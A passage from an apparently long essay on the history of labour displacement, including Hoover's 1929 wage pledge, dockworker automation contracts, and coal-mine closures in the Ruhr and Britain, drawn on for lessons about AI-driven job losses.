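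Operators over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Many younger operators would have left within a few years anyway, but older ones had often made a career of the job. In cities that did not switch, older operators were about 40 points more likely to be operators a decade later than similar women who had started in other work, compared with 17 points for operators aged 16 to 20.

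The transition took sixty years nationally, but each operator experienced only the change at her own exchange. A woman in Lawrence gained nothing from the fourteen extra years that operators in Lowell had. She also could not take her skills to a competitor, because Bell was usually the only telephone company in town. Attrition reduced dismissals, but the women who left were those who were ready to go, and those who most wanted to stay were still there when the machines started. A pension or a guaranteed transfer for these older operators could have prevented much of the harm without delaying the switch to dial telephones.

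## President Hoover's 1929 agreement with employers not to cut wages

AT&T's slow replacement of its operators was mostly unplanned, but in November 1929 the heads of AT&T, General Motors, U.S. Steel and other large American companies made a deliberate promise to President Herbert Hoover not to cut wages. Not cutting wages is different from not replacing workers with machines. Still, the promise is a direct test of whether large firms can restrain themselves without a law, because it was voluntary, it soon became expensive, and a firm that broke it could undercut the others.

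### The two conferences

The New York stock market crashed in late October 1929. On 21 November Hoover met leading executives at the White House in the morning and union leaders in the afternoon. Rose (2010), in *Hoover's Truce*, counts 23 executives, though the White House counted 22. Most ran very large manufacturers. The others came from utilities, department stores and a few smaller organisations. Two were there because they also headed regional business groups.

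The employers, each speaking for himself, said that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction" and recommended the same to the rest of the country, according to the White House statement that appears with Hoover's *Telegram Inviting Industry and Labor Leaders to Conferences at the White House* (1929). The union leaders promised in return not to seek wage increases beyond those already under negotiation. Henry Ford went further and agreed to raise his workers' pay from $6 to $7 a day, according to ANCHOR's *Disaster in the making*, a history of the period.

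On 5 December Hoover addressed more than 400 business leaders and asked them to extend the pledge to every industry. He said in the speech, *Remarks to a Chamber of Commerce Conference on the Mobilization of Business* (1929), that he was making a request, not dictating to business. The conference set up a 140-member committee to coordinate the effort and report on it. Nobody proposed a penalty for firms that cut wages.

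### Keeping up demand and avoiding conflict

Employers publicly justified the agreement by arguing that workers are also customers, so wage cuts across the country would reduce everyone's sales. This idea had spread in the 1920s, after employers cut wages harshly in the slump of 1920–21.

Hoover was also worried about unrest. *The Memoirs* reproduces his secretary's note of the November meeting, at which he warned that sudden wage cuts would bring "industrial strife, bitterness, disorder, and fear". He said the first shock must fall on profits, and wages could come down later, but no further or faster than the cost of living had already fallen. The public pledge did not mention that wages could be cut later.

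Rose points out that the first motive invites free-riding, because one company's wages are a trivial share of the nation's spending. According to Kaufman's *Wage Theory, New Deal Labor Policy, and the Great Depression*, the economist Paul Douglas warned in 1928 that it would be "suicidal" for a single business to raise wages in the hope of enlarging its own market.

Each firm also had a more selfish reason to keep the pledge, because cutting wages risked a strike or a union in its own plants. About a dozen of the largest companies belonged to the secretive Special Conference Committee, which compared labour policies and tried to keep unions out. Ohanian (2009), in *What – or Who – Started the Great Depression?*, describes its March 1931 meeting, where General Motors and Bethlehem Steel opposed wage cuts and the tyre maker Goodyear was considering one. The members mainly discussed how to deal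 with union organisers after a cut, so fear of unions was restraining them, but some were already preparing to break the pledge.

### Shorter hours and fewer workers

The pledge did not specify whether it covered hourly rates or weekly pay, and employers took it to mean hourly rates. Hoover had encouraged them to shorten the working week so that more people could keep their jobs. By September 1931, manufacturing employment had fallen by about 30% and the average working week by about 20%, according to Ohanian.

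A factory that employed 100 people for 50 hours a week at 50 cents an hour would have a weekly payroll of $2,500. If its employment and hours fell in line with those averages, it would have 70 people working 40 hours, and its payroll would fall to $1,400. The employer would have kept the promise not to cut wages, but the workers and former workers would together have 44% less pay to spend. Lower prices would make up for only part of that. An hourly wage pledge could not maintain the country's purchasing power while employers remained free to cut jobs and hours.

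The railways had made the same pledge and kept it for almost two years. During that time, the New York Central cut its staff by about a third, from 170,061 to 115,000, according to TIME magazine. It then began negotiating a 10% pay cut with the remaining workers.

Some critics accused employers of cheating, for example by dismissing people and rehiring them in lower-paid jobs. The journalist Alfred Bernheim wrote in late 1930 that it was "an absurd bit of romancing" to claim that wages had been maintained. Rose finds no real conspiracy, because many companies openly announced shorter hours and AT&T presented work-sharing as the humane choice.

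Work-sharing spread the losses. In the recession of 1921–22, manufacturing employment fell by about 25% and the working week by only about 3%, so the people who lost their jobs bore almost the whole burden. After 1929 employers relied much more on shorter hours, though they still dismissed a great many people. TIME reported that the American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, counted 3.7 million unemployed in the first winter.

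### Whether the pledge delayed wage cuts

Employers were slower to cut wages than in the previous slump. The union federation, using government figures, counted 92 wage cuts per hundred firms in 1921 and only 7 per hundred in 1930. But the pledge may not have been the cause, since the 1921 slump followed an unusual wartime boom and managers' views on wages had changed by 1930.

Rose searched newspapers, magazines and annual reports to find when each company represented at the November meeting first cut its hourly wages. He found dates for 13 of the 23. Only one, the American Radiator Company, cut wages before October 1931, by which time the economy had been shrinking for about 26 months. In the previous slump most of these companies had cut wages after about 14 months.

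To find out whether the promise itself mattered, Rose compared companies that had attended with others among the 200 largest industrial firms. He had usable dates for 55 firms in all.

| Comparison | Extra delay before attending firms cut wages |
|---|---|
| All 55 firms | 2.9 months |
| All 55 firms, allowing for differences between industries | 2.9 months, not statistically significant |
| Without four firms that cut wages very early in 1930 | 1.3 months, not statistically significant |
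| Without those four, allowing for differences between industries | 0.6 months, not statistically significant |

None of the four early cutters had attended either conference. It isn't obvious that Rose should leave them out, because if the promise worked, firms that had not made it would be expected to cut first. But a result that depends so heavily on four firms is fragile. Also, Hoover had invited very large companies, and in a survey from the time, companies with more than 10,000 employees cut wages about five months later than smaller ones.

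Rose therefore also compared large and small firms within the same industry. In the six industries represented at the November meeting, the largest firms waited about four months longer than the industry average to cut wages. In thirteen other industries there was no consistent difference. This is consistent with the agreement having a modest effect, though the invited industries may have differed in other ways.

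The December conference had no detectable effect. Industries that sent more of their firms or trade associations did not keep wages up longer than others. That may be because the December group was too large for Hoover and the press to watch, whereas they closely followed the companies from the first meeting. In April 1931, for example, the United Press news agency asked those companies' leaders whether they had kept their word.

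These comparisons cannot detect an effect that reached every firm equally. Hardly any large company cut wages before the spring of 1931, whether or not it had attended. Hoover may have helped create that general reluctance, since newspapers rarely discussed keeping up wages without mentioning him. But the strong evidence shows only that a small number of companies delayed wage cuts by at most a few months.

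### How the agreement ended

Textile companies were among the first large firms to cut wages. Pacific Mills did so in January 1930, Riverside and Dan River Cotton Mills in May 1931, and American Woolen in July 1931. A Rhode Island congressman complained that the industry was violating the agreement. Commerce Secretary Robert Lamont replied that the government could not interfere and that the White House conference had not included the textile industry. But every industry had been represented at the December conference, so Lamont was in effect excusing firms from the wider pledge.

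Pressure for wage cuts grew in the spring of 1931, much of it from bankers. Hoover lobbied against the cuts publicly and privately, but the committee of 140 disbanded in May, just as the first large wave of them began. Rose calls the timing circumstantial, so the committee's end may have resulted from the agreement's breakdown rather than caused it.

The steel industry held out longer. In late 1930 James Farrell, the president of U.S. Steel, said that steel wages were "not coming down". By September 1931 the industry was using less than a third of its capacity and beginning to lose a lot of money. U.S. Steel had already cut salaries in August. On 22 September it announced a 10% wage cut from 1 October, and Bethlehem Steel and Youngstown Sheet & Tube immediately announced the same cut. Smaller steel firms followed, and the cuts affected about a million workers, according to The Spectator's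 *American Wages* (1931). Large copper companies and General Motors soon cut pay too, and Ford did so in November.

William Green, the head of the union federation, said employers had broken a solemn pledge. The Rotorua Morning Post (1931), a New Zealand newspaper, reported that Julius Klein, a senior Commerce Department official, had warned there would be "hell to pay" if wages fell generally. But the administration could do nothing against the steel companies except express disapproval.

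The private terms, as Hoover described them, gave the companies an excuse for a 10% wage cut, because consumer prices had fallen by roughly 10% since 1929 and the cut took back little more than the gain from lower prices. But the public had never heard of this exception, and in 1932 U.S. Steel cut wages by another 15%, for a total reduction of 23.5%, according to TIME. Kaufman cites a study by Anthony O'Brien which found that wage rates fell by only about 2% in the first seventeen months of the Depression, but by more than 25% in the last eighteen.

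Shareholders bore some of the cost at first, as profits and dividends fell. Workers lost hours and jobs, and after September 1931 their wages fell as well.

### Whether the pledge made the Depression worse

Ohanian argues that Hoover's agreement was a major cause of the Depression. When prices fall but wages do not, each worker costs more relative to the value of what he produces. Suppose a man earns 50 cents an hour and in that hour makes nine items that sell for 6 cents each. His employer takes in 54 cents and gains 4. If the price falls by 10%, the employer takes in only 48.6 cents, loses money on every hour the man works, and will eventually dismiss him.

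Ohanian argues that employers agreed not to cut wages because Hoover offered them protection from unions. Ohanian built a model of the economy in which industrial wages and hours match those recorded between late 1929 and late 1931. In the model, national output at the end of 1931 is about 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Ohanian also compares industry with farming, where real wages fell by about 25% and people worked slightly more hours than before. The comparison is suggestive, but many farmers were self-employed, so they could not be laid off when prices fell.

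The 18% figure depends heavily on what employers expected. Ohanian assumes they thought the high wages would be permanent, so in his model they also cut investment, which is 55% lower by the end of 1931. He acknowledges that output falls only about 4% in similar models with the same wages if the high wages are temporary, though those models also leave out the restriction on hours. Hoover had asked employers to maintain wages "for the present", but Ohanian argues that new laws and court rulings were permanently strengthening unions. That argument makes his result depend as much on labour law as on the pledge.

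Kaufman doubts that Hoover had to push the large companies. Many had decided in the 1920s that stable wages made workers more loyal and productive, and they had little to fear from unions, whose membership had shrunk. He also observes that the wage cuts brought no recovery, as industrial production fell another 25% between September 1931 and July 1932. This evidence is weaker than he suggests, because the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was raising interest rates during the same slump, which could have outweighed any benefit from lower wages.

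*Hoover and Wages in the Depression* (Kuehn, 2011) raises a different objection, in reply to the economist Douglas MacKenzie, whose position is close to Ohanian's. Hoover had no means of forcing firms to comply, and the federal government barely collected wage data. He had also asked employers to maintain jobs and investment, and they did neither. Kuehn asks why Hoover failed at these if he was powerful enough to hold up wages. One possible answer is that the wage promise was cheaper to keep, because a company could still save money by shortening hours, while building a new plant meant spending it.

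Kuehn adds that average wages can rise in a slump even if nobody gets a raise. If a firm employs ten people at 40 cents an hour and ten at 60 cents, the average is 50 cents. If it then dismisses five of the lower-paid workers, the average rises to about 53 cents. This weakens arguments based on average pay, but not Rose's, because he used the dates when companies changed their wage scales.

Wages that stayed fixed while prices fell probably eliminated some jobs. The pledge is much less likely to have caused most of the damage, since the best direct evidence suggests that it delayed wage cuts by only a few months at the companies that made it.

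### A promise not to lay off workers

A promise not to lay off workers would leave employers even more ways to shrink than the wage pledge did. A company with 10,000 employees, of whom a tenth leave each year, could shrink to 7,290 in three years without layoffs by not replacing those who left. This would mostly hurt people looking for their first jobs, who couldn't prove that the company would otherwise have hired them. A promise to maintain total employment would be harder to evade, but companies could still cut hours, as they did after 1929, or give the work to contractors.

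Publicity helped keep the wage pledge in force. A cut in U.S. Steel's hourly rate was front-page news, so Hoover, the unions and other steel companies knew about it at once. Large layoffs attract similar attention, but a hiring freeze usually does not. Publicity works best on famous companies. The textile firms that cut wages early had less to lose from bad publicity, and an AI start-up with twenty employees would have even less.

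A no-layoff promise would probably become more expensive over time, as the wage pledge did. Falling prices made a fixed wage harder to afford each month, and improvements in AI would do the same to a fixed workforce. If a clerk costs 1 and a program does the same work for 0.3, keeping the clerk costs the company an extra 0.7, which rises to 0.9 if the program's price falls to 0.1. Employers in 1929 could hope that business would recover and make the old wages affordable again, but employers now have no similar reason to expect AI to become worse or more expensive.

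Jamie Dimon's offer to accept limits on layoffs assumed that the government would order them. Such an order would avoid one weakness of Hoover's approach because rivals would have to obey it too. It would still need to cover hiring and hours as well as layoffs.

Large companies kept their wage rates for almost two years. A similar delay to AI layoffs could be useful if governments used the time to prepare support for workers. Hoover's administration relied mainly on employers, charities and local governments for that support. The United States did not create a national unemployment insurance system until 1935, nearly four years after the steel companies cut wages.

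## American ports: containers after 1960 and automation limits today

In October 1960, employers in America's Pacific ports signed a contract with the dockworkers' union that, unlike Hoover's wage pledge, was binding and backed by money. The employers gained the right to use machines that would eliminate jobs, and in return they paid into a fund for the men already working on the docks.

### How containers removed dock work

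Before containers, longshoremen loaded and unloaded ships by moving separate barrels, bales and crates. Employers hired them by the day and usually had more applicants than work. *How Much Does Law Matter?* (Kagan 1989), a comparison of American and Dutch ports, explains that the logical remedy for dockworkers was a cartel that would limit who could work on the docks and make every employer hire from that group.

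After Pacific dockworkers went on strike for 83 days in 1934, federal mediators called for hiring halls in each major port and let the union choose the dispatchers who assigned the jobs. Work rules then limited how much a gang could lift at once and set how many men each gang needed, which spread the work among more people.

Container shipping began in 1956. A factory could now pack its goods into a steel box, and a crane could lift the box onto a ship without dockworkers handling the contents. Ships' time in port fell from a week to, in some cases, a day, according to a description quoted in Air Freight News. Ports eventually needed far fewer longshoremen. The Port of New York and New Jersey had 35,000 in the 1950s and 3,500 when Capital & Main counted them decades later, although they were handling much more cargo.

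### The 1960 agreement

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) let employers change working methods, use labour-saving machines and stop hiring unnecessary men. Longshoremen would no longer handle the same cargo several times on the dock. Loading cargo by hand normally took a gang of 13, including the boss, but employers could use nine men where machines put the cargo in place.

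In return, the employers promised $5 million a year for five and a half years. With $1.5 million already in the fund, the total was $29 million. Part of the money guaranteed a minimum number of hours' pay each week if new methods reduced a man's work, but not if slow trade did. The fund also paid for benefits such as early retirement, which the union and the employers could jointly make compulsory.

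Both sides had reasons to keep to the terms. If the union broke them by stopping work, the employers could reduce their payments by up to $13,650 a day, almost exactly one day's share of the $5 million. The employers had also capped what they owed, so if the fund ran short, everyone's benefits would shrink in proportion.

The contract guaranteed pay to "all present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, "minus attrition", so the workforce could shrink as men left or retired. It did not explicitly forbid layoffs, and it left out casual workers, partially registered men and anyone who joined later. AT&T's operator workforce had also shrunk through attrition, but nobody had guaranteed the income of those who stayed.

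The union had given up work rules that slowed mechanisation in exchange for protection against its effects. By 1963 it even wanted faster mechanisation. According to Air Freight News, it complained that employers were raising output by working the men harder, and it demanded forklifts and other machines.

The longshoremen did not need all of the money at first, because trade was booming, partly because of the Vietnam War. According to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, a local history, the fund still held $13 million when the contract ended in 1966. The union voted to pay it out in $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 full-time longshoremen, and the next contract dropped the weekly pay guarantee, so the men had neither protection when containers arrived in large numbers soon afterward.

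### The 1971 strike

On 1 July 1971 about 15,000 longshoremen began the first strike along the whole Pacific coast in 23 years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1974), in *Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975*, attributes the dispute mainly to containers, which had sharply reduced the available work. The union wanted a full week's work or pay for its members. It also wanted them to pack and unpack containers, a job that was going to warehouse workers in the Teamsters union.

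President Nixon's administration obtained a court order that sent the men back to work in October. The strike resumed in January and ended in February 1972, after closing the ports for 134 days in all. Congress had passed a law to impose compulsory arbitration, but the two sides reached a deal before Nixon signed it.

The settlement guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to those in the class below, but it capped the employers' liability at $5.2 million a year, or $100,000 a week. If the wage was $5 an hour, 36 hours cost $180, so the money could support only about 550 fully registered men with no work at all, less than 4% of the workforce.

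The government then weakened the deal. A federal wage-control board cut the first-year raise from 72 to 42 cents an hour. After freight companies complained, a judge struck down a tax of $1 a ton on containers that outsiders had packed. An explicit promise to reduce the registered workforce only by attrition, unless both sides agreed otherwise, came in June 1973, nearly thirteen years after the original agreement.

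The negotiators of 1960 did not foresee how much work would leave the docks. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, notes that longshoremen had once kept track of cargo and planned how to load each ship. Office workers with computers took over these tasks, and warehouses moved miles inland. AI could cause the same problem, because a contract that protects an accounts clerk from being replaced by her employer's software may not stop the employer from outsourcing all its accounting to another company.

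### Guaranteed income on the Atlantic coast

A separate union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas. It resisted containers more strongly and eventually won a guaranteed annual income. The New York plan topped up a man's wages and government benefits to a fixed minimum, according to a 1986 court ruling by Judge Mahoney.

Suppose the minimum was $20,000, and a man received $9,000 in wages and $4,000 in unemployment pay. The plan would give him the other $7,000. If he then earned another $1,000 on the docks, his supplement would fall by $1,000, so he would gain nothing from the extra work.

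This guarantee lasted much longer than the Pacific one. The NYSA-ILA contract for New York still provided for the fund in 2004–2010, and Levinson reports that a tax on containers was still financing payments in 2005. The guarantee protected incomes for decades, but the New York workforce still shrank.

### The 2024 strike and the contract to 2030

In October 2024 the ILA closed container ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts for three days, its first strike along both coasts since 1977. News reports put the number of strikers between 20,000 and 45,000, and the lower figures probably count only container handlers. According to Drake, of the US Chamber of Commerce, these ports handle 56% of the country's containerised imports and 68% of containerised exports. President Biden declined to use his legal power to intervene. The employers agreed to raise pay by 62% over six years, and the two sides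 put off the question of automation until January.

On 12 December President-elect Donald Trump met the ILA's leaders and took their side. He wrote that the money automation saved was "nowhere near the distress, hurt, and harm" it caused workers (Boak 2024, *Trump tells dockworkers union facing expiring contract that ports shouldn’t install more*). The union says Trump also phoned the employers during the meeting. The two sides reached an agreement in January, and the union's president gave Trump full credit.

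Here a very powerful politician clearly supported limits on automation, even though his administration has mostly opposed regulating AI. This carried little political risk, since he could present the dispute as one between American workers and foreign shipping companies. His influence is also easy to overstate, because the ban on full automation dates from the 2018 contract, according to FreightWaves, and the new contract allows much of the automation he had criticised.

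Members approved the deal with nearly 99% in favour, Fortune (2025) reported. USMX's *Master Contract*, named after the employers' alliance, sets these rules until 30 September 2030:

| Equipment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, meaning "devoid of human interaction" | Not allowed |
| Remotely operated cranes that move containers between ship and shore | Not allowed |
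| Rail-mounted yard cranes already in use | Existing operation and staffing continue |
| New yard cranes, which stack containers | Remote operation allowed, but an operator must control the container's movement when serving ships or trucks, with at least one operator per crane while both are being served |
| Other new technology | Allowed after agreement on staffing and worker protection, or after arbitration |

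Minor technology that does not affect jobs or hours can skip the last procedure. Otherwise, an employer must announce its plans and negotiate locally for up to 120 days. A joint committee then has 30 days to settle any remaining disagreements. If it can't, an arbitrator makes a binding decision. The process takes about seven months plus the hearing, so the union can delay most technology but can't veto it. An employer that breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day to a fund for local dockworkers, who may stop work if the employer refuses to acknowledge the violation.

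Semi-automated cranes can therefore keep spreading. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* cites a Port of Virginia plan to add 36 to its existing 116. Pacific ports have gone further. One Long Beach terminal has driverless trucks and fully autonomous cranes. S&P Global reports that the Pacific union's 2023 deal specified how many mechanics automated terminals must employ, but that the union had less success offsetting its earlier concessions on automation.

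The Atlantic limits do not appear to have stopped investment. In 2026 a terminal in Elizabeth, New Jersey, ordered 34 electric yard cranes for delivery by the end of 2028, according to ILH's *APM Terminals Elizabeth orders 34 Konecranes electric RTG cranes* (2026). The announcement does not describe the cranes as automated, so the order is not yet a test of the new staffing rules.

### Customers and future workers

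Critics object that these deals enrich a small group at the expense of everyone else. Kagan found in 1989 that container terminals in Rotterdam were more efficient and cheaper to use than American ones, largely because American unions imposed constraints. Dutch dockworkers were less able to demand such constraints because shipping companies could switch to ports in neighbouring countries.

The Journal of Commerce (2024) estimated that the new Atlantic pay rates would add $4.95 billion to labour costs through 2030, or roughly $6 a year for each of about 130 million American households. An industry executive it quoted put the cost at $3.2 billion a year, or about $25 per household, and said consumers would pay it. The executive had an interest in a high figure. Neither estimate includes the cost of limiting automation, which could matter more in the long run.

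New dockworkers also get less than existing ones. The starting wage was $27 an hour in October 2024, 60% of the top rate of $45, and will be $30 in October 2029, 48% of the top rate of $63. New workers can catch up after four years if they work at least 800 hours in each, but people who never get onto the docks receive nothing. Employers still pay current workers "container royalties", which the union first negotiated in 1960 to make up for work lost to containers, though hardly anyone who lost work then can still be on the docks.

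The objection is weaker against the 1960 agreement, because customers got something in return. Levinson credits the agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports. If the employers had refused to pay, the union could have kept its work rules and fought each new machine. Paying insiders can be worthwhile if it speeds up a change that benefits many others, but it does nothing for the young people who would have had those jobs.

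### What gave dockworkers their power

A dispute in November 2026 shows how much power a few workers can have when they control a bottleneck. About 250 security guards at Los Angeles and Long Beach, 2% of the ports' workers, threatened to strike. They control the terminal gates, and the employers said a strike would disrupt terminals that handle more than half of the cargo, according to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations* (2026). The employers had offered to raise full-time guards' average earnings from more than $170,000 a year to $198,000. The two sides reached a tentative deal on 21 November, which still needed union members' approval, according to gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026).

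Workers who control a bottleneck also need to be organised to have bargaining power. In the 1920s shipping companies could get round a strike in one Pacific port by sending their ships to another, which is why dockworkers wanted a single union for the whole coast. Group bargaining by employers also helps limits on automation hold. A contract that covers every major port on a coast prevents a terminal from gaining an advantage over its neighbours by automating faster, so it largely solves the free-riding problem that would defeat voluntary restraint. It does not cover foreign ports, and Boak mentions a highly automated one under construction in Mexico.

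Few of the workers most exposed to AI have these advantages. If 200 claims clerks at an insurance company went on strike, the company could send their work to a contractor or try software that does it, so the strike might speed up their replacement. Clerks also work for thousands of employers, mostly without a union, and usually have no restrictive work rules to trade for a fund. Hollywood screenwriters are an exception because they have one union and work for a few large studios that bargain together. In 2023 they won limits on the use of AI after striking for nearly five months.

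Even dockworkers' power may not last. Employers want automated equipment partly to make strikes less effective, according to Labor Notes. Workers who control a bottleneck therefore have a reason to bargain before the machines can run without them, as the Pacific union did in 1960.

Office workers might gain some leverage by joining a union with people whose physical work is harder to replace. In 2012 a few hundred clerks went on strike at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, partly over who would do their work and where. Thousands of dockworkers refused to cross their picket lines, and the dispute affected about $1 billion of trade a day. A hospital's billing clerks would have similar leverage if the nurses were willing to walk out with them.

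## Coal in the Ruhr and Britain, and American factory towns after 2000

Dockworkers could bargain over machines because ships could not unload without their labor. Miners and factory workers have less leverage once customers can buy cheaper goods elsewhere. Where one industry employs much of a town, local shops also lose customers when that industry declines.

The Ruhr area of western Germany, the British coalfields and many American factory towns lost their main employer, but under very different arrangements. Imports and other fuels caused many of the job losses, so not all are labour displacement in the strict sense. But a worker who loses his job to imported oil faces much the same search for work as one replaced by a cutting machine.

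### How the Ruhr's mines closed

German hard-coal mines employed 607,300 people in 1957, about 500,000 of them in the Ruhr. Imported oil and American coal then began to undercut the mines, and by 1970 they employed 252,700 (Dahlbeck, Gärtner and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the historical structural change*). The Ruhr's last mine closed in December 2018.

Rising productivity explains more of the early job losses than falling sales do. Between 1957 and 1970, coal output fell by about a quarter, but employment fell by 58% because output per man-shift more than doubled. If employment had fallen only in line with output, the mines would have lost about 147,000 jobs instead of 355,000.

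The German federal government at first mainly helped the miners and propped up demand for their coal. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) describes how the government found short-term jobs for 16,000 workers and offered others early retirement or retraining, partly funded by a tax on imported oil. Power stations that burned German coal got tax breaks. From 1974 to 1995, households also paid a levy on electricity, the "coal pfennig", to support the industry.

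Closing pits in an orderly way was hard while many companies owned them, because an owner who closed a pit lost its customers to the others. In the late 1960s the government threatened to withdraw all benefits from the mining companies unless they merged. More than twenty of them put their mines into a single company, Ruhrkohle AG (RAG), which started in 1969 with 52 mines. The old owners kept their land, housing and the most profitable parts of their businesses. RAG could close its worst pits and move the miners to better ones without losing sales to a rival.

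Through the merger, the miners' union gained equal representation on RAG's supervisory board, and the company had to negotiate terms for the workers whenever it closed a pit. A 1951 law already let the miners' representatives block the appointment of the director responsible for staff.

From 1971 an underground miner over 50 who lost his job could draw "adjustment money" for up to five years and then a miner's pension. The federal government paid two-thirds of the cost and the mining states paid the rest. Suppose a mine employs equal numbers of men of every age from 20 to 59 and hires nobody new. If the men retire at 60, a quarter of them will leave within ten years. If they retire at 50, half will leave in that time without the company dismissing anyone. German mining employment fell by 55% in the 1990s, so early retirement had to be combined with transfers and departures to other jobs.

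In 2007 the German government passed a law to end coal sales subsidies by 2018. Some organisations wanted to end them in 2012, which they thought could save €4 billion to €10 billion. Unions, mining companies and Social Democrats won the later date, arguing that it gave workers enough time to retire. A miner who was 39 when the law passed would turn 50 in 2018. The mines employed about 33,000 people in 2007 and 4,125 in the final year.

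The Ruhr avoided mass dismissals, but Furnaro and colleagues' claim that no coal worker became unemployed directly seems too strong. Their own list of benefits includes severance pay for miners who lost their jobs after 1966 and an allowance for unemployed miners.

Fear of unrest played some part in this. In 1997 the federal government planned to more than halve its coal subsidy by 2005, which would have left 30,000 of 85,000 jobs, according to Eurofound. Thousands of miners went to Bonn to protest. The government then agreed to a plan that cut 30,000 jobs by 2002 and left 56,000, according to a European Commission decision published by Lexaris. The miners won more money, but the job losses slowed only slightly, from a planned rate of nearly 7,000 a year to about 6,000.

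### What the subsidies cost

Between 1950 and 2008, Germany's federal government gave the hard-coal industry €331 billion in direct and indirect subsidies, or about €545,000 for every job the industry had in 1957. Governments spent this money to secure the fuel supply as well as to protect jobs.

By 2005 the subsidy was €75,000 a year per employee, more than the average salary in the industry. The government could have paid every miner his full wage to stay at home and still saved money, before counting the cost of closing the mines. The subsidy acted as a brake by keeping the pits open. Paying the miners directly would have been a buffer for their incomes, but it would not have helped the suppliers who depended on the pits.

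The Ruhr did much worse than its miners. Unemployment there reached 15.1% in 1987/88, compared with 8.4% across West Germany. In 2015 it was 11.5%, still about three points above the national average. Since older miners mostly retired early, much of the burden must have fallen on others, including young people who would once have become miners.

### British closures before and after the 1984 strike

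The British state owned the coal industry from 1947. In 1967 the government published a plan to cut mining employment from 425,000 to 195,000 by 1975, or nearly 26,000 jobs a year. *The Closure of Michael Colliery in 1967 and the Politics of Deindustrialization* (Phillips, 2015) shows that closures in the 1960s were more extensive than those of the 1980s, though people remember them much less. Scottish mines lost 49,000 jobs between 1958 and 1967 and 15,000 between 1977 and 1987, but the later loss was a larger share of the workforce (71% compared with 60%).

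The National Coal Board, which ran the industry, generally negotiated closures in the 1960s. Scottish miners expected it to consult their union and find them a transfer or a comparable job elsewhere, and they sometimes enforced this. When the board announced in 1959 that it would close Devon Colliery, about 25,000 miners joined an unofficial strike. The pit still closed the following March, but the delay gave the board time to find local jobs for all the men.

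A harder case came in 1967, when a fire killed nine men at Michael Colliery in Fife, the largest pit in Scotland, with 2,184 workers. The board moved 784 of the workers to nearby pits almost at once, about 500 men over 55 took early retirement, and some 200 younger men left for other industries. Local managers wanted to spend £4 million to reopen the pit, which would have employed up to 1,500 people, but the board in London refused and the government would not overrule it. Instead, ministers improved the incentives for firms to move to the area, and a large distilling company arrived within a year.

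Attracting new employers did not always work so well. The government spent £4 million on a computer factory in nearby Glenrothes. The American company that ran it promised 1,000 jobs, never employed more than 500 people there, and closed it in 1982.

The approach changed under Margaret Thatcher. In 1981 her government retreated from a plan to close 23 pits after miners went on strike. It then stockpiled coal and prepared the police for a longer dispute, according to The Ecologist's *An unjust transition*. When the Coal Board announced new closures in March 1984, miners began a year-long strike that involved 142,000 of them at its peak (Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, 2025). They went back to work without an agreement.

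In England 170,000 men lost mining jobs between 1984 and 1997, equal to a quarter of all male employment in the coalfields. According to the European Economic and Social Committee, they received relatively generous redundancy payments, and there were also transfers, pensions and some retraining. But the government sometimes offered the best payments only for a short time and only if the pit closed, which put pressure on miners to accept.

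In *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal*, Rud, Simmons and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the miners lost in earnings by comparing each displaced miner with a similar manufacturing worker (FREE Policy Briefs, *The Cost of Climate Change Policy*, 2022). A year after losing their jobs, the miners earned 80–90% less than the comparison group, and those who had found work earned 40% less. This suggests that only a sixth to a third of the miners were working. The miners' earnings were still lower fifteen years later, and they lost four to six years' pay in total.

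Official unemployment figures left out much of the job loss, because many former miners moved onto benefits for people too ill to work and were no longer counted as unemployed. According to a study of the coalfields quoted by Channel 4, the share of working-age men who were neither working nor looking for work doubled between 1981 and 2001, to more than one in five. *Twenty years on* (Beatty, Fothergill and Powell, 2007) found that men's employment had recovered strongly by 2004, but not enough to make up for all the lost coal jobs.

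### Full employment and better planning

In the early 1960s unemployment was below 1% in West Germany and about 2% in Britain. By the mid-1980s it was more than 8% in West Germany and above 11% in Britain. Low unemployment may therefore explain the quiet closures of the 1960s as much as good planning does.

The Ruhr's history supports this. German mining employment roughly halved between 1957 and 1967, before the merger and the main early-retirement scheme. Yet the coal crisis did not raise unemployment in the Ruhr until the mid-1960s, because steel and metal firms were hiring. Most of the men who left the mines in the early years found metal-industry work nearby, according to the World Resources Institute's *The Ruhr Region's Pivot from Coal Mining*. After 1970, planning was much more elaborate and the mines lost only a fifth as many jobs a year, but unemployment in the region rose, partly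 because the steel industry was also in trouble.

Planning made a much bigger difference to the miners themselves. In the 1980s and 1990s, both German and British miners lost jobs in a weak labour market. In the Ruhr, most could move to another pit or retire on a tolerable income, while British miners suffered the large losses that Rud and colleagues measured. British mining also shrank faster, so the comparison reflects the pace of closures as well as the support for miners.

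Some American evidence separates the effect of the job market from these other differences. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs from 1980 onwards. The men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their former earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. On this evidence, a strong job market halves the loss, but the remaining loss is still large. The finding also makes Goldman's expectation that firms will automate most in recessions more worrying.

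### American towns and Chinese imports

American factory towns had neither the Ruhr's planning nor its local alternatives. In 2000 Congress agreed to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization the next year. Imports of furniture, clothing and electronics then grew very quickly, and nobody controlled how fast American factories closed.

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from the goods it made. For example, if a zone has 10,000 workers, including 5% of the country's furniture makers, and furniture imports from China rise by $400 million, the zone's share of the rise is $20 million, or $2,000 per worker. The economists added up these figures for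 every manufacturing industry.

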